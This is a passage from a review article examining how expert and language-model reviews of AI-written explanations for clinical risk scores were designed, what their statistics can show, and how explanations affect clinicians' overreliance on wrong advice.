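| Own reasoning | The explanation captured the key factors the clinician had considered (9); it repeated what the clinician already knew (11) |
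| Communication | The clinician would use the explanation with colleagues, patients or families (10) |
| Guidelines | The tool made suggestions outside guidelines or medical evidence (12) |

None of the twelve statements is about whether the text was correct. The last one comes closest, but a suggestion can follow the guidelines and still be wrong for the patient.

The specialists answered statements 1 and 2 after finishing the case, when they had already read everything, so their answers can't be used to compare the score alone with the score plus an explanation. To isolate the effect of the explanation, they would have had to record their confidence in the score before seeing the text.

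Greater confidence is also not always an improvement. For example, a good explanation should make a doctor less sure of the "low risk" label for the 85-year-old man with a score of 0.208, because his risk could be on either side of the threshold. If the tool raised confidence for all ten patients, it was probably overstating the certainty of some predictions.

### The outside specialists' opinions

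Yu and colleagues report that the specialists felt highly confident using the risk score with the tool, and that both consistently said it improved their risk assessment. They generally found the explanations of risk clear and useful, though in some cases the text added little to the score. They also felt it captured the key factors in their decisions.

The specialists liked the idea of using cost curves to show trade-offs, but had difficulty learning to combine population figures with information about one patient. Agent II also confused the two.

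The specialists valued the suggestions for reducing uncertainty but found some too generic, or incomplete for very complex cases. They also found that explanations of complex cases could be too long. They had little concern about departures from guidelines and reported no false sense of reassurance.

All of this comes from the paper's own summary. Two people rating twelve statements for ten patients would produce 240 ratings, and the paper publishes none of them. Readers can't tell how high "high confidence" was, whether the emergency doctor and the cardiologist agreed, or whether their opinion of the tool changed between the patient with a risk score of 0.025 and the one with 0.62.

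### Why the two reviews disagree

The reviews conflict most clearly over agent IV. Statement 7 concerns the panel with agent IV's text. Yu and colleagues report that this guidance "was rated positively" and helped assess future risk, but Sjöland gave the same agent her lowest scores. In the paper's discussion, Yu and colleagues also call forward-looking guidance unsatisfactory, but they don't make clear whose opinion that is.

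Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Sjöland's complaint that advice was ungrounded and the specialists' lack of concern about guidelines can both be right. Careful adjustment of diuretics, for example, is standard care in heart failure but had no basis in the 86-year-old's record.

More of the gap between the ratings comes from the different questions, since the specialists rated mostly how helpful the tool was, while Sjöland also rated its accuracy. Her scores for agent II show that one person can judge the same text very differently on the two. Agent II would look like a success if only her first column had been published. But the different questions can't account for agent IV, which she scored at only 2.60 in that column as well.

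Sjöland and the specialists also had different tasks. Sjöland was looking for faults from a list, and an unrealistic recommendation was one to record. The specialists were working through cases, and a doctor doing that can take one good suggestion from a panel and ignore four poor ones after a few seconds each. This could explain the conflict over agent IV, though Yu and colleagues give no evidence about how the specialists read the panels.

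More worryingly, the specialists may have taken useful, fluent text to be accurate. In the published feedback, no specialist points out that CAP's screen falsely attributed the savings to avoiding home care, although one may have done so in a comment that the paper leaves out.

An explanation with this kind of error could even score higher on statement 9, which covers whether the explanation captured the clinician's own key factors. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study of hospital staff, some participants wanted explanations to fit their existing mental model. A senior doctor in newborn care preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Most doctors would agree with agent II that the 86-year-old's NT-proBNP raised his risk, but it probably lowered his score, so an explanation that matched the doctor's reasoning would have been wrong about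 the model.

Finally, Sjöland may be a stricter judge than the other two, and one person's accuracy scores can't rule that out. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 15 experts rated the same ten outputs, so the researchers could measure agreement. About 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median for that output, but individual scores for medical accuracy ranged from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.49. A study with only one of those reviewers could have produced a noticeably different result.

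Yu and colleagues could test most of these explanations with the same ten cases. If the two specialists filled in Sjöland's form and she answered their twelve questions, any remaining differences would come from the reviewers rather than the questions. An answer key listing the errors in each text would show which reviewers had found those errors.

### False reassurance, decisions and outcomes

The finding about false reassurance is weaker than it sounds. Doctors who are still falsely reassured don't know it, so a questionnaire can detect only the cases they have already noticed. Statement 6 is also attached to agent III's panel, which suggests further tests, rather than to agent I's, which is the most likely to reassure a doctor because it describes the model as "highly reliable" in assigning the 86-year-old a low risk. Researchers could measure false reassurance by putting known errors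 into some explanations and counting how often clinicians act on those errors.

The CAP review didn't record whether the specialists would have chosen home care or hospital, either before or after they saw the tool. It also had no comparison group that used the score without the text. The specialists might have been nearly as happy with the risk score and a list of the patient's abnormal results, so their approval can't be credited to the language model alone.

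A planned study of other heart failure models has a more informative design. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven risk prediction on clinical decisions*, Ten Broeke, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) describe how 80 clinicians from eight hospitals will assess 375 cases drawn from real patient records. Each clinician will decide on 25 cases, first without a model, then with one, and finally after seeing what happened to the patient over as much as five years. The final decision is the reference standard, so the researchers can test whether the model moved the clinicians towards the choice they would have made with hindsight.

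On average, about five clinicians will assess each case, so the study will also show how much clinicians differ without any tool. It will not fully separate the model's effect from the benefit of a second look, since every clinician sees the case without the model first. The published abstract describes the design but contains no results. It also doesn't mention language-model explanations, so CAP would need its own version of the study.

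Decisions are worth measuring directly because a risk score may not improve them. In the REVEAL-HF trial, researchers randomly assigned 3,124 people with heart failure to usual care or to a group whose clinicians received alerts with a risk score. According to AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction*, a news report from a managed-care journal, the scores did not improve clinical decisions or rates of hospital admission and death. An explanation might make such a score more useful, but two specialists' increased confidence is not evidence that it would.

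The ratings also apply only to text that GPT-4.1 wrote from one set of prompts. A newer model might avoid the arithmetic errors and commanding tone, but it would still have no information about the home care programme's risks unless the developers added it.

### Publication since the review

Yu and colleagues presented CAP at the European Society of Cardiology's digital and AI summit in November 2025, and the *European Heart Journal – Digital Health* published the abstract in January 2026. They describe the system there as "generally well received" by clinicians, but they give no scores and don't mention that there were three reviewers or that one of them was an author. The preprint and its supplement describe the review in much more detail.

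The team has also built a newer model that predicts both the risk of death and the risk of an unstable course with readmission. Dippel, Yu and colleagues trained and tested it on records from 42,820 patients (*Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure*, 2025). It produces no written explanations, and they state that prospective studies with clinicians are still needed to show whether it is useful in clinical work.

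A larger review of the explanations could still follow. One of CAP's grants supports AIcares, a home care project that runs until August 2027. *Advancing Heart Failure Management through AI-Driven Telemonitoring in Specialized Home Care Setting*, the project description published by the funder, Vinnova, includes plans for a language-model interface that would communicate predictions to care staff.

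## How other expert reviews were run and what their scores show

Three other teams have tested explanation tools with more cases or more reviewers than CAP had, and all three report excellent results. In emergency psychiatry, 99 of 100 explanations contained no error. In intensive care, a language model's ratings agreed almost perfectly with clinicians' ratings. In cardiology, 11 of 12 specialists agreed that the reports increased their trust. Only the psychiatry team checked whether the explanations matched the prediction model.

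### One hundred explanations in emergency psychiatry

Ahmed and colleagues drew 100 explanations at random from their tool, which predicts whether psychiatric patients will return to the emergency department within 30 days. Two reviewers assessed the explanations separately, each with access to the patient's record, the SHAP rankings and statistics for the whole patient population.

| Dimension | What the reviewers checked | Explanations without an error |
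|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Numbers and timing match the record and the population statistics | 99 of 100 |
| Clinical consistency | The explanation agrees with medical knowledge | 99 of 100 |
| Logical coherence | The explanation does not contradict itself | 99 of 100 |
| Feature attribution accuracy | Factors have the rank and direction that SHAP gives them | 99 of 100 |

The only error was a 92 that should have been 93, and the reviewers graded it as minor.

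The four identical scores are odd, because a wrong digit makes an explanation factually inaccurate but doesn't make it illogical or change which factors it names. The paper also states that all 100 explanations agreed with the SHAP rankings, which would be a score of 100. The reviewers classified each explanation as "error-free" or "containing error(s)", so the table may repeat that one verdict four times.

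The paper reports perfect agreement between the reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of 1.0. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Both reviewers flagged the same explanation, so p_o and kappa are both 1. This perfect score depends on that single explanation. If one reviewer had missed the wrong digit, they would still have agreed on 99 of 100 explanations, but kappa would have been 0, because two raters who almost never report an error would agree that often by chance.

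The two reviewers the paper calls experts were a medical student with clinical training in emergency medicine and psychiatry and a graduate student in clinical informatics. Of the 33 studies in the review *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* that compared a model's output with human labels, 10 also relied on trained non-experts such as medical students. A careful student can compare numbers with a chart as well as a professor can, but it takes more experience to judge whether an explanation fits psychiatric knowledge or whether an error could change a patient's treatment.

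The check on SHAP rankings may also have been too easy to pass. In the protocol's example, an explanation gives earlier visits as the most important factor, and the reviewers confirm that this factor is at or near the top of the SHAP summary plot, which covers all patients. An explanation could therefore pass by giving the factor that matters most on average, even if it was wrong about the patient in question.

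Another reason to doubt the 1% error rate is that two of the influential inputs were often wrong. Before making any predictions, the team used a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to sort free text into categories such as the patient's home environment and exercise habits. It was right 63% of the time for home environment and 70% for exercise. If 20 of the 100 explanations mentioned the home environment, reviewers who compared them with the original notes should have found about seven errors, but they found none.

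Perhaps few explanations mentioned these inputs, or the reviewers compared the text with the extracted categories instead of the notes. In the second case, the score shows that the explanations matched the tool's data, which may have been wrong about the patient. For comparison, He and Martens found at least one error in 31 of 100 narratives, although they deliberately kept the worst of four runs.

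### A quality scale for intensive care reports

Yeh and colleagues rated their intensive care reports on a scale called IMPACT, which they adapted from DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging written information about treatments. IMPACT has 25 items, each scored from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 100. The items cover integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness.

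Six clinicians, including intensive care doctors, residents and nurses, first worked in panels of three to rate 90 reports written by GPT-4o. Two language models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rated the same reports. Claude's scores agreed so well with the clinicians' averages that the team used Claude as the only rater for the rest of the study. No clinician scored the 1,080 reports in the main experiment, which tested whether the prediction and SHAP values improved GPT-4o's writing.

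| Change | Average score before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add risk and SHAP values, simple prompt | 68.4 to 69.8 | 1.4 |
| Add risk and SHAP values, detailed prompt | 72.3 to 77.6 | 5.3 |
| Add risk and SHAP values, five-turn conversation | 88.6 to 89.8 | 1.2 |
| Replace the simple prompt with the conversation, keeping risk and SHAP values | 69.8 to 89.8 | 20.0 |

Adding the predicted risk without the SHAP values raised the averages by only 0.4 to 1.0 points. Reports written without the predicted risk still averaged 88.6 with the best prompt, so the scale must mostly measure something other than how well a report explains that risk.

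The structure of the reports suggests that the score measures how complete and useful the whole clinical report is. Each report had five parts: an interpretation of the risk factors, recommended tests, suggested treatment, follow-up plans and a summary. Only the first part is mainly about what put the patient at risk, and GPT-4o could write even that from the patient's data.

Yeh and colleagues give other reasons for the small gains. The best prompt already scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. They also suggest that SHAP values add little when a patient's results are clearly extreme, and might help more with borderline results. Both explanations are plausible. The team could test them by giving GPT-4o another patient's SHAP values. If the scores stayed the same, the scale could not detect an unfaithful explanation.

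The scale may also reward length. In a comparison of eight language models, GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 96.0, and used about 9,400 tokens (word fragments) per report, three times as many as GPT-4o. The two Llama models produced the shortest reports and scored lowest, at about 78. GPT-5 mini's count may include reasoning that readers never see, so its reports may not have been three times as long. Intensive care doctors have little time to read, so a scale that rewards comprehensiveness should also penalise text they don't need.

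### Why Claude and the clinicians agreed so well

The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than disagreement between the raters. The ICC was 0.836 among the clinicians and 0.979 between Claude and the clinicians' average.

An ICC depends heavily on how varied the rated items are. Two people guessing the weights of a mouse, a dog and a horse will agree almost perfectly, even if neither can tell a heavy dog from a light one. Three prompts of very different quality each produced 30 of the 90 reports, so raters could agree closely just by noticing which prompt had produced a report.

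The main experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With risk and SHAP values included, the three prompts averaged 69.8, 77.6 and 89.8 (standard deviations 2.7, 2.6 and 1.8), for an overall average of 79.1.

Variance between prompts = [(69.8 − 79.1)² + (77.6 − 79.1)² + (89.8 − 79.1)²] / 3 ≈ 67.7

Variance within prompts = (2.7² + 2.6² + 1.8²) / 3 ≈ 5.8

About 92% of the variation (67.7 of 73.5) is therefore between prompts. Two raters who recognised the prompt every time but otherwise varied their scores at random would have an ICC of about 0.92. The published coefficient is for averaged ratings, so an agreement of *r* between two raters becomes 2*r*/(1 + *r*), or 0.96 here. This means two raters who couldn't tell a good report from a bad one for the same prompt would come close to the published 0.979.

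Claude may still have been a good rater, but the main experiment compared reports written with the same prompt and found differences of 1.2 to 5.3 points. We would need the agreement within each prompt to know whether Claude can measure such small differences as clinicians would. Yeh and colleagues also calculated agreement for each part of the reports (0.855 to 0.977), but those figures pool the three prompts too.

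### Language models as raters

The argument for using a language model as a rater is mainly practical. Claude gave 99,000 item scores to 3,960 reports in the two later experiments. Panels of three clinicians would have had to give 297,000 to rate the same reports. Claude also rated consistently, with an ICC of 0.994 when it scored the same 90 reports three times.

A consistent rater can still be wrong. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that language models may agree with each other because they share training data, and that Claude may prefer text that resembles its own. They compared Claude with clinicians only on text by GPT-4o, then used Claude to rank seven other models. If clinicians dislike GPT-5 mini's long reports and Claude doesn't, the ranking would be wrong, and the comparison on GPT-4o's text could not have shown this.

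Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, object more broadly to having language models evaluate each other's output. They call this problematic because such models produce misinformation, and they expect human reviewers to remain the gold standard in the near future. The objection is weaker now that language models have improved a great deal, but even a better model can't judge faithfulness without the SHAP values.

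A team could have a language model rate every report and clinicians rate a random sample from each prompt and each model. This would cost far less than having clinicians rate every report, and it would show where the two kinds of rater disagree.

### Twelve cardiologists and the question of trust

The third tool classifies single heartbeats as normal or abnormal and does not predict a future event, but it produces explanations in the same way as many risk tools. It calculates SHAP values for electrocardiogram (ECG) measurements, puts the largest into a prompt, and has a language model write a short report. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, showed 12 practising cardiologists the same set of reports in random order and asked how far they agreed with five statements.

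| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| The report increases trust | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| It provides new clinical insights | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| I would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The 91.7% who reported more trust are 11 people. None of the five statements is about whether a report was correct.

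More trust is good only when it is warranted. When this system labels a beat abnormal, it is right about 93% of the time. If the reports increase a cardiologist's trust in every such label, they also make the roughly 7% that are false alarms more convincing. A useful explanation would increase trust in the correct labels and reduce it in the wrong ones, for example by showing that a false alarm depended on a badly measured interval.

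The survey could not test this, because the paper doesn't mention any reports on misclassified beats. Both published examples are correct and easy. In the abnormal one, the heart's main electrical spike lasts 162 milliseconds, well above the usual limit of about 120, and the wave after it is upside down. A cardiologist could see both on the trace without any explanation. The system has a module that detects tampering with the ECG signal, so the researchers could easily have made some reports that doctors ought to distrust.

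The survey also can't show that the written text increased trust, because the published examples combine the ECG trace, a SHAP chart and the text, and the cardiologists may have liked the chart. Clinicians often like SHAP charts. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP explanations that involved no language model, and their average scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.60 out of 5.

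In another study, *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, and many liked that the charts matched their clinical experience. One was pleased to see NT-proBNP ranked first because it "matches what I would have guessed". Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". People can evidently like an explanation because it matches what they already think, or before they understand it.

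Khalid and colleagues fairly describe their survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they treat the 91.7% as evidence that the reports solve the "black box" problem.

### What a small sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers check ten explanations and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. An exact 95% confidence interval includes every rate that would make such a result at least 2.5% likely:

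(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

So even if reviewers find no serious errors in ten cases, almost a third of all explanations could still contain one. The same method gives the other intervals in this table.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No serious error in 10 explanations | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| No serious error in 100 explanations | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
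| 1 error of any kind in 100 explanations | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 11 of 12 cardiologists report more trust | 91.7% | 61.5% to 99.8% |
| 9 of 12 would use the tool as an aid | 75% | 42.8% to 94.5% |

The psychiatry data came from 42,464 visits over five years. If the tool had explained every prediction, an error rate of 1% would mean about 425 faulty explanations, and a rate of 5.4% would mean about 2,300. To bring the upper limit on the error rate below 1%, reviewers would have to check at least 368 explanations and find no errors.

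These intervals account only for chance in the choice of cases. They assume that the cases are a random sample and that reviewers notice every error. If the psychiatry reviewers noticed only half the errors, the best estimate would rise from 1% to 2%, and the whole interval would move up too. Asking more questions about each case doesn't make up for having few cases. If two specialists each answer twelve questions about each of ten patients, they produce 240 ratings, but the sample is still ten patients.

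### Choices that decide what a review can find

The three reviews differ in ways that matter more than their scores.

| | Emergency psychiatry | Intensive care | Arrhythmia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 2 students | 6 clinicians, then Claude | 12 cardiologists |
| Explanations reviewed | 100 | 90 by clinicians, 3,960 by Claude | A small set of examples |
| Checked against SHAP values | Yes | Not described | Not asked to |
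| Severity of errors | Three grades | Not graded | Not graded |
| Comparison | None | With and without the prediction | None |

To check an explanation, reviewers need to see the SHAP values and the patient's record, as the psychiatry reviewers did. A student can compare the explanation with these but is less able to judge the medicine, so a review also needs clinicians. Students and clinicians should probably do separate jobs, because a doctor who spends the session comparing numbers has less attention left for noticing bad advice.

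**Wrong predictions.** The psychiatry model found only 34% of the patients who returned, and about one in five of the patients it called low risk came back within 30 days. An explanation for a patient the model missed can be free of errors on all four dimensions and still falsely reassure a doctor. A random sample mixes these cases with the correct ones. Because the outcomes of real cases are known, reviewers could instead group the cases by whether the prediction was right before judging the explanations. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* grouped calls by whether the model had been right about the caller's risk, then had people evaluate the explanations.

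None of the three papers describes adding known errors to the explanations, so nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also find three genuine ones, the true number of genuine errors is probably nearer five. The planted errors should include some that sound medically sensible but get the direction of a factor's effect on the score wrong.

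*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) studied one-sentence patient summaries, not risk scores, but its design would suit both. For each of 99 real visits, an emergency physician saw two summaries in random order, one by GPT-4o and one by the doctor who had treated the patient, without being told which was which. The team also gave GPT-4o a list of medical abbreviations, partly so that its style wouldn't reveal which summary it had written.

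GPT-4o's summaries averaged 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, and the doctors' averaged 3.40. Without the doctors' score, a reader might take 4.18 for a mediocre result. The accuracy score for CAP's agent I was 4.20, but there is no score for a doctor's explanation or a plain SHAP list for comparison.

The pairing also accounts for reviewers' strictness. The 21 physicians differed in strictness by about as much as the two kinds of summary differed in quality, but each physician rated both summaries of a case, so a strict reviewer lowered both scores.

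Even this design favoured GPT-4o. The reviewers checked both summaries against the notes that GPT-4o had received, but the treating doctors had also talked to and examined their patients, so a true statement based on those encounters could look invented. Golchini and colleagues therefore treat GPT-4o's measured advantage as a likely upper limit. The choice of reference material can decide the result, and a review of risk explanations has the same problem if it checks them against the SHAP values but not the clinical notes.

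A language model can write a different explanation each time it receives the same prompt. If it makes a certain mistake in one run out of five, a review of a single run has an 80% chance of missing it. Testing the tool therefore requires generating the explanation several times for the same patient. Claude scored some of the intensive care reports three times, but this tests how consistently Claude scores.

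Ahmed and colleagues graded the severity of errors by their possible effect on care: none, a risk of misinterpretation, or an effect on decisions. Without such grades, writing 92 instead of 93 counts as much as reversing the effect of a patient's main risk factor.

Few studies make all these choices well. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated a language model's answers. Most panels had five members or fewer. Of the 26 studies in clinical settings, two rated potential harm and two rated whether repeated answers stayed the same. Tam and colleagues found that only 41 of 142 studies (29%) reported blinding their reviewers. Studies of decision support, where errors are especially dangerous, had a median of two reviewers.

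### What the published guidance covers

Tam and colleagues turned their findings into QUEST, a framework for planning a human evaluation, carrying it out and resolving disagreements, and then scoring the results. It lists 17 qualities to rate, in five groups covering the information, the model's reasoning, its style, possible harm, and users' trust. Accuracy and trust are in different groups, so a team that followed QUEST would not substitute one for the other.

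QUEST's 17 qualities do not include faithfulness to a separate prediction model. QUEST is for language models in general, most of which answer questions or summarise notes rather than explain another model's output. A team could follow it closely and never compare an explanation with the SHAP values, so researchers evaluating a risk tool need to add that check themselves.

*The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, by contrast, is a checklist of 19 main items that authors should report about a medical study of a language model, starting with the task, the target population and the outcome to be predicted. Two newer checklists are *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), for studies of medical summaries, and *REporting checklist for FoundatIon and large laNguagE models (REFINE)* (2026), for language models and other large general-purpose models in medical research.

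Clear reporting helps readers find a study's weaknesses, though it doesn't fix them. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, stated that their reviewers were students, so readers can judge whether "expert" is the right word. Standard definitions would also help, since Yang and colleagues found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others. The CAP column has a similar problem, as it appears under three names.

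DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, applies to a later stage, when clinicians first use an AI system with real patients on a small scale. It covers how people work with the system as well as how well it performs. None of the three tools had reached that stage in these reviews.

### Newer models and older evidence

The reviews mostly tested models that are now old. CAP used GPT-4.1, and the clinicians in the intensive care study rated only text by GPT-4o. Ahmed and colleagues used Llama 3 to extract information from notes, but don't make clear which model wrote the explanations. By late 2026, OpenAI's newest models were two generations past GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The wider literature also tests old models. Of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 70 tested a version of ChatGPT, and none of the studies was published after July 2025.

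Some reviews now cover newer models on related tasks. In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, four evaluators rated the models' interpretations of blood count reports. They practised on 20 reports until their agreement (kappa) reached at least 0.7, then rated anonymous outputs in random order. Medical journals don't yet seem to contain a comparable review of risk score explanations written by models now available to hospitals.

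Newer models would probably make fewer of the errors that reviewers found in older ones, such as wrong numbers and misread fields. GPT-5 mini scored 5.6 points higher than GPT-4o on the IMPACT scale, and the newest model that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested made the fewest mistakes about direction. The published error rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would respond to the same prompts.

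Better models also make the reviews harder to run. If only one explanation in 500 contains a serious error, a sample of 100 will contain none about 82% of the time. If a small model scores 96 out of 100 on a scale, there is almost no room left to rank stronger models. As the writing improves, the remaining errors will be harder to spot without an answer key.

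## What wrong explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Doctors read explanations to make decisions about patients, but the expert reviewers judged the text and did not measure whether it improved those decisions. An explanation improves decisions if it helps clinicians follow the prediction model when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. High ratings of the text can't show whether it does this. Researchers call it overreliance, or automation bias, when people follow a tool's output even though it is wrong.

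### When more acceptance pays off

Suppose a hypothetical tool recommends one of two options, so a clinician who rejects wrong advice makes the correct choice. Without an explanation, clinicians accept 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. With one, they accept 85% and 60%. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, the explanation changes the share of correct decisions by

0.15*p* − 0.30(1 − *p*)

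| Share of advice that is right | Correct decisions without explanation | Correct decisions with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 80.5% | +10.5 points |
| Two in three | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | 62.5% | −7.5 points |

The same explanation can therefore be helpful with one prediction model and harmful with another. Even when the model is right 90% of the time, the explanation leads clinicians to follow more wrong advice. Among 1,000 patients, they follow 135 more pieces of right advice, but also 60 pieces of wrong advice instead of 30. The explanation does more harm than good if following a piece of wrong advice is more than 4.5 times as harmful as ignoring a piece of right advice.

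A model can also be right much more often about one label than the other. At a threshold of 0.20, 92% of the CAP test patients labelled low risk survived the year, but only 40% of those labelled high risk died. Suppose doctors judged whether each patient would survive, and an explanation had the hypothetical effect on both groups. Their accuracy would rise by about 11 points for the low-risk patients and fall by about 12 points for the high-risk ones. A study that reported only the average would show a gain of 1.5 points.

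### Right and wrong diagnoses of skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong AI advice in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. In a second, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of many skin conditions.

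Each participant saw 12 images, each with an image model's diagnosis. The model was right about ten of the images shown to each lay person and an average of 9.5 of those shown to each physician. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the diagnoses with one of four additions: the model's confidence, a heat map of the image, similar images, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images, wrote the explanations. It received the image model's diagnosis and had to give reasons for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong. CAP also uses a language model to explain another model's output.

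The table shows how much each format changed the lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. In all four formats, the loss was about 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI in general, but no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

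The written explanations still gave the best overall result, because the AI was right on about five in six images. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they raised the result by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the written explanations would do worse than the bare diagnosis with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

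Higher-quality text didn't protect people much either. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the AI was right, text had its clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images among the explanations the dermatologists had rated poor. When the AI was wrong, text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

### Were the physicians really resistant?

The physicians' results look much more reassuring, because wrong AI diagnoses hardly changed their accuracy in any of the four formats. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that physicians form their own opinion first and compare the AI's reasons with what they have learned, so they notice bad reasons.

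That may be true, but this experiment could hardly have shown the opposite. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have relied on it too much without becoming less accurate. Measuring overreliance here would require counting how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong answer.

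Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who followed the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that expertise helps, although the measure has a similar weakness. The researchers called people "deferential" if they were right only on images where the AI was right. A physician who disagreed with every wrong AI diagnosis but named another wrong disease would count as deferential. This definition may partly explain why deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's diagnoses, since good diagnosticians are more likely to correctly diagnose at least one image that the AI got wrong.

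The physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The explanations clearly helped physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with them and 0.08 without the AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. This matters because a doctor who knows they are unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

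### From skin images to hospital patients

The lay people's results show how a fluent explanation can affect readers who can't check it. Doctors reading about a risk score may be closer to that position than the physicians in the skin study were, because those physicians could look at the photograph and see whether a border was irregular. The 86-year-old's doctor can look up his albumin level but can't look up whether it lowered his score.

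A biopsy can usually disprove a melanoma diagnosis, but the man's death within the year wouldn't show that his risk score of 0.10 was wrong. Doctors therefore get little of the feedback that might teach them when to distrust a risk tool.

The physicians in the skin study had only a photograph, without the patient's age or history. A hospital doctor has examined the patient and may have good reasons to reject a score. So the effect sizes probably don't transfer to heart failure, but studies there still need to test right and wrong advice separately.

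An older experiment used patients more like CAP's. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

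University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians' unaided accuracy was about 73%. Predictions from an ordinary model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Systematically biased models made the clinicians less accurate. According to Healthcare Dive, explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

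Those explanations were images, and Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand what such an explanation communicates. Written text should make that easier, but a doctor who understands the sentence "his albumin lowered his risk" still cannot tell from it whether albumin lowered the model's risk score.

### Acceptance is not accuracy

Some comparisons of explanations provide little evidence about whether clinicians' decisions are correct. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) reports that three experienced doctors agreed with diagnoses significantly more often after reading a language model's explanations. More agreement is an improvement only when the diagnoses are right. The paper also reports potential errors in 5% to 30% of the model's outputs.

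The same caution applies to comparisons between text and SHAP values. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hur and colleagues as showing that natural-language explanations outperform raw SHAP scores for clinical decision-making. If "outperform" means that clinicians accept more of the advice, the result fits both rows of the hypothetical example that show no gain. It would support explanation tools only if clinicians also made more correct decisions.

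### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure overreliance directly by planting errors in a model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

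| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the second group had no errors. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on the three cases without errors, their top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was presumably even larger.

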